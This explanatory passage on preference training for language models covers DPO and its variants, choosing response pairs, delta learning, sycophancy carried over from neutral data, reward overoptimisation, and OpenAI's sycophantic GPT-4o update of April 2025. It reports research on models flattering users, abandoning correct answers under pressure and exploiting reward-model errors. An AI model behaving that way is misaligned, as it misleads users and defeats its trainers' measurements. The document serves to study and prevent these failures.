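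Human volunteers, mostly Stanford students, also compared the two directly and preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The researchers used the same comparisons to test GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to judge only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also prompted to consider conciseness. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it matched people's judgments more closely. Changing the prompt shifted GPT-4's results by seven points, more than the four-point lead in its win rate, so the human comparison is the stronger evidence.

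The third task, dialogue, had no real comparison with PPO because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They instead compared DPO with best-of-N sampling, using 128 responses per prompt, which they regarded as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well with a fraction of the computation at generation time. It was also the only computationally efficient method to beat the dataset's chosen responses.

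Some of those chosen responses were poor. For example, the chosen answer to "what is 7 plus 2" was 11. The DPO model answered nine but then described an invented "arithmetic-prefix method" for memorising numbers. GPT-4 preferred the answer of 11 and called it correct.

### Variants of the loss

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO. Four of the best known are identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), simple preference optimisation (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). In the table, a is a response's average log-probability per token under the policy, and the response's odds are p/(1 − p), where p = exp(a).

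| Method | Loss | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | (ℓ_chosen − ℓ_rejected − 1/(2τ))² | Gives the difference between the log-ratios a finite target |
| KTO | λ × (1 − σ(β × (ℓ − z₀))) for a good response; λ × (1 − σ(β × (z₀ − ℓ))) for a bad one | Learns from single responses marked good or bad, without pairs |
| SimPO | −log σ(β × a_chosen − β × a_rejected − γ) | Needs no reference model, and corrects for length |
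| ORPO | −a_chosen − λ × log σ(log odds_chosen − log odds_rejected) | Combines SFT and preference training in one stage, without a reference model |

IPO addresses a weakness in DPO's use of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response to another, but the dataset contains only three judgments of the pair. There is a 51% chance that all three favor the first response. It then wins every comparison in the data, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward. To fit this perfectly, DPO would have to reduce the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the value of β. Most datasets have just one judgment per pair, so this problem is common.

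Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this because a separate reward model never fits the data perfectly. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and depends on stopping early. IPO replaces the log-odds of winning, which can be infinite, with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. The result is the squared loss in the table, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in this form. The parameter τ plays the role of β. If τ is 0.1, the target is 5, and training pushes the difference back down if it goes higher. In DPO with β = 0.1, a pair with a difference of 5 still has a weight of 0.38, and training continues to increase the difference.

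The argument assumes each pair can be fitted independently, but a network shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting judgments on similar pairs also limit how far the margin on any one pair can grow. The experiments in the IPO paper used small artificial choice problems, not language models, so they do not show how much the problem matters in practice.

An older method, SLiC-HF, limits the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses more bluntly. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the ranking part of its loss drops to zero once the chosen response leads by a fixed amount. A second term continues to train the model on good responses.

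KTO suits products that collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response at a time. A good response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the reference point z₀, which is normally an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that λ can differ between good and bad responses, which helps when a dataset contains many more of one kind than the other. The original paper, *KTO* (2024), reports results that match or exceed those of methods that need pairs, but concludes that no single loss is best for every setting.

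SimPO has no reference model, so β only scales the difference between the two average log-probabilities, and γ sets how large the scaled difference should be. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight falls below one half only when the chosen response's average log-probability is more than 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. Using a β value from DPO can therefore be dangerous. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO's performance collapsed with β = 0.1 and three passes over the data, so its experiments used β = 2.5 and a single pass.

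In the early tests for *Tulu 3*, only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model's score of 55.7. Standard DPO scored 55.2, and SimPO scored 51.8 and 52.9 with two settings. This is weak evidence against standard DPO, which was run only once, for three passes. Length-normalised DPO also scored below the SFT model after three passes at the same learning rate, so the number of passes may explain much of the difference between the two versions of DPO.

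## Choosing the responses that go into a pair

The person who builds a DPO dataset decides in advance which responses the policy can learn from. Many projects now generate these responses with other models instead of sampling them from the reference model. Some use one model to generate every chosen response and a weaker model to generate every rejected one.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

A pair is on-policy if the model being trained wrote both responses, and off-policy if the responses came from another model, a person or an older dataset. Even pairs sampled from the reference model become off-policy as training changes the model. Online DPO therefore works in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a judge labels them, and training continues on the new pairs.

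Off-policy pairs can be reused and can contain better answers than the policy could write, but their main weakness is coverage. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss puts almost no constraint on responses that are missing from the dataset. Suppose the only pairs for the toy prompt compare A with C. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when A is 6.8 times as likely as C. A policy that gives A 68% and C 10% satisfies this, but so does one that gives A 6.8%, C 1% and the wrong answer D nearly all the rest. Training would seldom reach the second policy, because it starts from a sensible model and moves in small steps, but the loss would be just as low if it did. With on-policy pairs, a policy that had started to write D would produce it in the next round, where D would lose the comparison.

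According to the same paper, an update makes a response more likely if its true win rate against the responses it is paired with is higher than the win rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it is lower. The change is proportional to the gap between the two rates and to how often the response appears in the data.

At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the predicted win rate is 50% for every response. The mediocre answer C can then move in either direction, depending on its opponents:

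| C's opponents | C's true win rate | First update |
|---|---|---|
| Only D | 88% | C becomes more likely |
| Only A | 27% | C becomes less likely |
| Responses sampled from the reference model | 38% | C becomes less likely |

A dataset that pairs mediocre answers with terrible ones trains the policy to write mediocre answers, at least until the predicted win rate matches the win rate in the data.

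Training on one response can also change the probability of similar responses, which the rule doesn't account for. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they trained on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely because updates for similar responses interfered with one another.

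Their experiment with fresh samples gave modest gains. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised stage of the open model Tülu 3, and a standard preference dataset. They replaced each chosen response with the best of several samples from the model, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, with samples from the improved policy, the figure was 58.6%. The second policy had also trained for longer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from sampling on-policy.

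### What repeated rounds do

Online training creates a feedback loop because each policy generates training data for the next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop mainly for IPO, the variant of DPO with a finite target, and finds similar behaviour for DPO. In each round, the ideal IPO policy follows the same formula as the ideal RLHF policy, except that τ replaces β and a response's average win rate against the sampled responses replaces its reward.

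Suppose that a prompt has two equally likely responses and 60% of people prefer the first. Their win rates then differ by 0.1, and with τ = 0.1 one round raises the first response's probability to 73%. If the reference model stays fixed, further rounds leave it there. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, each round adds the same advantage again, and the probability reaches 88% after two rounds and 99% after five. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy collapses in this way for any number of responses if people's preferences are consistent enough. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, though a small τ can still bring the policy close to it.

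Cyclic preferences can prevent the policy from settling. In the earlier example, two out of three raters prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed to friendly, and friendly to brief. Once the policy writes mostly brief answers, friendly ones win most comparisons and become more likely, which then helps detailed ones, and so on. According to the paper's formula, with a fixed reference and only on-policy pairs, these swings persist if τ is below about 0.1. The threshold falls to about 0.05 if half of the sampling comes from a fixed older source. If each policy becomes the next reference, the swings persist at any τ as long as some of the sampling is on-policy.

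The experiments simulated these updates on sets of four responses, using preferences derived from human ratings. They did not train a language model, so they cannot show how many rounds a real project could run safely. Still, a team that plans several rounds has good reason to keep a fixed reference model and mix in some older pairs.

### Delta learning

Developers usually try to find the best possible chosen responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of the chosen one. On this view, a model can improve from a pair even if it could already write something better than the chosen response.

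Their simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as imitation would predict. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, while training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it close to the original, at 6.1. The policy had learned the direction of the difference between the responses and gone far beyond anything in the data. This is useful if the responses differ in accuracy, but it would be a problem for almost any difference in style.

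In the larger test, Geng and colleagues tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, for which GPT-4o had ranked responses from many strong models at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts but used only two small models from the same family. The larger model wrote every chosen response and the smaller one wrote every rejected response, with no judge.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
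|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. Data from the best pair of small models matched the expensive data, although the chosen responses came from a model no better overall than the model being trained. Labelling by size was also fairly accurate: GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of these pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, about the same as labelling by size.

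Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training made the policy worse when the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were chosen over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During these runs, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. The researchers suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than the policy's own that training suppressed good behaviour.

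They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle to the correct direction. Two weak teachers may both point mostly the wrong way, but if the chosen teacher is closer to the correct direction, subtracting the rejected teacher's direction from the chosen teacher's leaves a vector that points partly the right way. The rest of that vector is error, which in a space with many dimensions rarely lines up with the student's own mistakes. The student therefore improves, provided that training stops before the error accumulates. A language model is far more complicated, but the argument shows why weak teachers need not limit a stronger student.

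### The preference data of Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* applied delta learning on a large scale, using Qwen3-32B to generate the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B to generate the rejected ones. The developers compared DPO on these pairs with training the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate only the chosen responses.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
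|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2 on these tests, so imitation failed even though the teacher was much stronger. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, imitating a stronger model helped. The developers suggest that it failed here because the SFT data already contained better responses than Qwen3-32B's. DPO also made the model worse at following precise instructions.

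For the version without written reasoning, the developers also had GPT-4.1 choose pairs of responses from a pool of models. Their first attempt scored 55.4, no better than an older dataset at 55.5, probably because nearly all the models in the pool were good and the two responses hardly differed. Adding weak models to the pool raised the score to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Delta pairs alone scored 57.6, and combining them with the GPT-4.1 pairs scored 60.4, so the model seems to learn somewhat different things from each kind.

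Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while mathematics scores were still rising. The larger model's responses were longer, by more than 564 tokens in a fifth of the delta pairs. To keep the policy from learning to write needlessly long responses, the developers removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the model trained on the filtered pairs did better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

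### When the label identifies the author

If one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, the label records who wrote the response. Suppose that someone sees two responses, y₁ and y₂, without labels. If C is the chosen model and R the rejected one, the probability that C wrote y₁ is

σ(log (p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)) − log (p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give a response. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log (p_C / p_R) as the reward, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. DPO on such pairs therefore rewards anything that C does more often than R, whether that is solving equations or using bullet points.

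Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a feature of style gives away. If C uses it in a share p_C of its responses and R in a share p_R, guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

½ + ½ × |p_C − p_R|

If model C writes every chosen response and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while model R writes every rejected response and uses them in 30%, then guessing from bullet points alone which response was chosen is right 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't weaken this shortcut, because the same two models still write every pair. The shortcut is weaker when the responses come from a varied pool of models and a judge picks the winner, because the model that uses bullet points more often sometimes loses.

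On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected responses using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks. Its AUROC, where 50% is chance, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. Length was also a clue, as Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a dataset of responses from many models, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs.

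The policies trained on responses from a single pair of models did poorly. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.80 points from the original dataset, which used many models and a judge, but lost an average of 0.14 points when the same prompts were used with only two models and no judge. During training, policies distinguished chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on the single-pair data, yet they scored lower on benchmarks. When Curci and colleagues used responses from nine models, still without a judge, three of the four policies they tested did better than with single pairs, though none gained as much as from the judged data.

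These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT on delta pairs and scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original data. The two studies used different policies and teacher models, and nobody has isolated which difference matters. Curci and colleagues also didn't test whether removing the style features restored performance. For now, mixing delta pairs with judged pairs from a varied pool, as the Olmo developers did, is the safer choice.

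### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A policy can also pick up behaviour that is absent from the pairs. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, replied with one of 11 objections such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

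| Training of Olmo-3-7B | Answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta pairs only | 35–38% |
| DPO on delta pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

(The paper gives both 35% and 38.1% for the delta pairs.) The later reinforcement learning stage left the rate at 33%.

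Almost nothing in the data resembles this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of about 260,000. An AI judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with an opinion the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Individually, the pairs seem to discourage sycophancy.

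The difference came from the teachers, since Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The trained policy abandoned correct answers far more often than either teacher, much as the policy in the headings experiment wrote more headings than any response it was trained on. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies with different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained most of the variation in the policies' rates (R² = 0.76). Imitating the chosen responses produced less than half of the rise, while IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO all gave rates of 34 to 44%. The contrast between responses therefore seems to matter more than the particular loss.

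The researchers used the model's internal activations to find the examples most closely linked to the change, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples with the same technique had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. A subset of 25,000 pairs selected for sycophancy also had little or no more effect than 25,000 random pairs. Apparently, examples throughout the dataset each contributed a little to the sycophancy.

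Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy with a rate of 0.6% answered only 39% of ordinary test questions correctly, compared with 56% before DPO. This was partly because many of its answers were too long for the test. A varied pool of teachers is a better option. Tülu 3's own judged data lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while delta pairs for the same prompts raised it to 27.0%.

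The test covers one narrow kind of sycophancy in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo-3-7B gave way about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. DPO changed only the response to vaguer pressure.

### What to check before training

The first check is the quality gap, which a judge can measure by scoring a few hundred chosen and rejected responses from 1 to 5. If the averages differ by much less than half a point, weaker rejected responses will probably help more than better chosen ones. The second check is to compare the dataset with responses sampled from the policy. If neither response in a typical pair resembles what the policy writes, training may not correct the policy's own mistakes.

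The next step is to test how well length and formatting predict the label. Counting how often the chosen response is longer takes minutes, and a logistic regression on a dozen formatting features takes little more. Mathematics, code and chat need separate tests, because opposite patterns in different subjects can cancel out in the total. If a result is far above 50%, the dataset needs more varied teachers or a filter on length.

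Testing the two teachers would have revealed the problem with sycophancy, which reading the pairs would not have done. Before generating any data, a team can test both models for sycophancy, needless refusals and any other behaviour it cares about, and look at the ratio of their rates. If the model that writes the chosen responses has a rate of 14% and the one that writes the rejected responses has a rate below 1%, the difference is a problem, even though 14% seems harmless on its own.

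A trial run can confirm the result if it is large enough. Olmo-3-7B's rate rose from 12.5% to only 14.3% with 10,000 delta pairs, a change that a team could easily dismiss, but it reached 27.3% with 50,000.

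## Deciding when to stop: reward overoptimisation

Preference training usually improves a model at first, but if it goes on for long enough, the responses get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising. The scores are a poor guide to when to stop, because they come from the same reward model whose errors cause the decline.

### How a policy finds the reward model's errors

A reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. Training favours high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the error happens to be positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions. The real share of any gain in the score is then

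variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are 3 and 1, three quarters of every gain is real. Further training achieves less than it seems to, but it never makes the responses worse.

Quality falls when the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses that model was trained on. If longer answers won almost every comparison in the training data, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, even after extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

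Adding a fifth response, E, to the toy case from the first section produces both the rise and the fall. E is as bad as D, with a true reward of −1. The reference model writes it once in a thousand attempts (taken from A's share), so no rater has seen it, and the reward model wrongly scores it 4. The other four scores are correct. As before, the best policy for a given β multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results.

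| β | Share of E | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.10 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 81% | 3.62 | −0.43 |

As β falls to 1, the policy mostly moves probability from C and D to A and B, and E remains too rare to matter. Below 1, most of the probability moves to E. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the shift to E.

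The decline is abrupt because β divides the reward model's error inside an exponential. The reward model overrates E by 5 points, which multiplies E's weight by exp(5), or about 148, at β = 1 and by exp(10), or about 22,000, at β = 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the shortfall from training on an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward's errors and with 1/β.

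### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve with human raters would be expensive, because every point needs many judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

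One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring sample was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and here the choice from 30,000 samples had a good gold score again. Averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

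The curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. This β is a fitted coefficient, not the weight on the KL penalty.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where the KL divergence is 25 and the gold reward is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. The gold reward falls back to zero at d = 10. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak at d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples. With β = 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which would take about 150 samples.

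For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, d is 4.5 and the KL divergence is 20. With β = 0.1, d would be about 8,000, so coefficients fitted to one method can't be used for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. At least in this setting, the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it.

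β fell with reward model size, smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, so a larger reward model mainly postponed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

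The KL penalty made runs settle closer to the starting point, but it didn't change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. In effect, it only stopped training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a team can't take a safe limit from one method and apply it to the other.

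### Why DPO overoptimises too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

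With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as policies moved away from the reference model. With the smaller values of β, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of one pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

The 1-billion-parameter model started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO deteriorated least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters, which supports the argument for giving the difference between log-ratios a finite target. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards predicted the win rate well.

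This happens because of how DPO represents rewards. In RLHF, a reward model can overrate a bad response without harm until the policy writes it. In DPO, the implicit reward is β times the policy's log-ratio, so overrating a response means writing it more often. The loss also barely constrains responses missing from the data, as the earlier example with A, C and D showed.

Rafailov and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which a prompt has three possible responses that start out equally likely. Two annotators disagree about the first two, so the dataset contains both orderings, and nobody has judged the third. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the first two responses are equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third 98%.

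Training a small network on a toy problem with a single preference pair moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair under all three losses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Gao and colleagues treated their gold model's scores as correct by definition, so their experiments leave out the mistakes of the people who give feedback. Those mistakes mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

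The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

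The usual tests did not detect the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to rely on the positive results.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

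The trial with users was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well on both the reward and the trial. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives results for a version without the new signal, so how much the signal contributed to the problem is uncertain.

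### Length and agreement

Length is the best-documented bias of reward models, and reinforcement learning tends to lengthen responses even when developers try to prevent it. Whether responses get longer or shorter depends on what the reward model measures. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that summaries became too long when models were rewarded for general quality and too short when they were rewarded for factual accuracy, presumably because a short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

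In DPO, response length explained more of the implicit reward in small models than in large ones. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of the loss that corrects for length. This changed the win rates, but they still rose and then fell, so length is only one of the features that a policy can exploit.

A bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to detect, because agreeing is often correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an analysis of human comparisons in which responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, even after controlling for truthfulness. If all the raters share this bias, checking whether they agree with one another won't reveal it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from shared working conditions.

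Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour responses that endorse a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") to factual questions, then generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections.

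A small gap in scores can have a large effect. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its responses, and the reward model gives endorsements 1.0 and corrections 0.5. The best policy multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(0.5/β). With β = 0.5 the rate rises to 40%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 97%. A smaller β means stronger optimisation here, whereas Shapira and colleagues use the opposite convention. If corrections score higher, the same arithmetic makes endorsements rarer. A model that almost never endorses the mistake initially is less affected.

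Their experiments with best-of-n sampling followed this pattern. Choosing from more samples made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored endorsements higher, and less sycophantic on the others. More optimisation therefore moves the policy further in the direction of the reward model's bias.

The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the rate at 20%. The paper proves that the right penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but does not test it in training. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy under training may learn to evade the detector, just as it exploits a reward model.

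### Early stopping on fresh judgments

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints during training, have people compare each one's responses with those of the starting model, and keep the checkpoint that does best. These judgments have to be new because the old comparisons cover only old responses, and a second reward model trained on the same data probably shares the first one's errors.

The main resource needed is raters' time. With 100 comparisons, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to choose between neighbouring checkpoints. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.5 points. At two minutes each, 1,000 comparisons for each of five checkpoints would take about 170 hours.

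Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested early stopping on two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment. In both, the same model as the policy, prompted to act as a grader, provided the reward, while a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. The scores given by the stronger model rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. The turning point varied considerably between runs, so the step count from an earlier run is not a reliable guide to when to stop.

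Early stopping prevents damage, but it can't make up for a weak reward model. Stopping at the first decline gave Qwen only 8%, and Haiku only 39%, of the improvement they got from training on the expert's own scores.

### Reward ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose that the five scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 4.0:

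| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.13 |

If the scores are averaged, the policy can still gain reward by exploiting the errors of one reward model. The other two rules don't reward this, although taking the lowest score can be too conservative.

The researchers again used a gold model in place of people, and flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation with up to 12,500 samples, and the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold reward, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

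Ensembles don't help when all their members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch and built reward models from each. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members came from the same run, but both kinds still rewarded formulaic answers from an assistant, because every member had learned to score them highly.

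Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent reward models an ensemble is worth. If J reward models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

With five reward models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.7, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise it above 2. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so when all five reward models agree, only an outside judgment can show whether they are wrong.

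Five reward models take five times the memory and scoring time of one. With 6 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, they need 60 gigabytes instead of 12. Pretraining each one separately would take far more compute. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure uncertainty using less memory and compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates it from a single trained reward model, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards instead of one score.

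### New comparisons on current outputs

The most thorough remedy is to correct the reward model where the policy has started to exploit it. A team pauses training, collects comparisons of the policy's current responses, retrains the reward model and then resumes training the policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model in place of human raters. After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergences. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

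The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round. Both choices take more compute, because the reward model's training set grows with each round and the team has to repeat the whole reinforcement learning run. Averaging the scores of the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least with small reward models.

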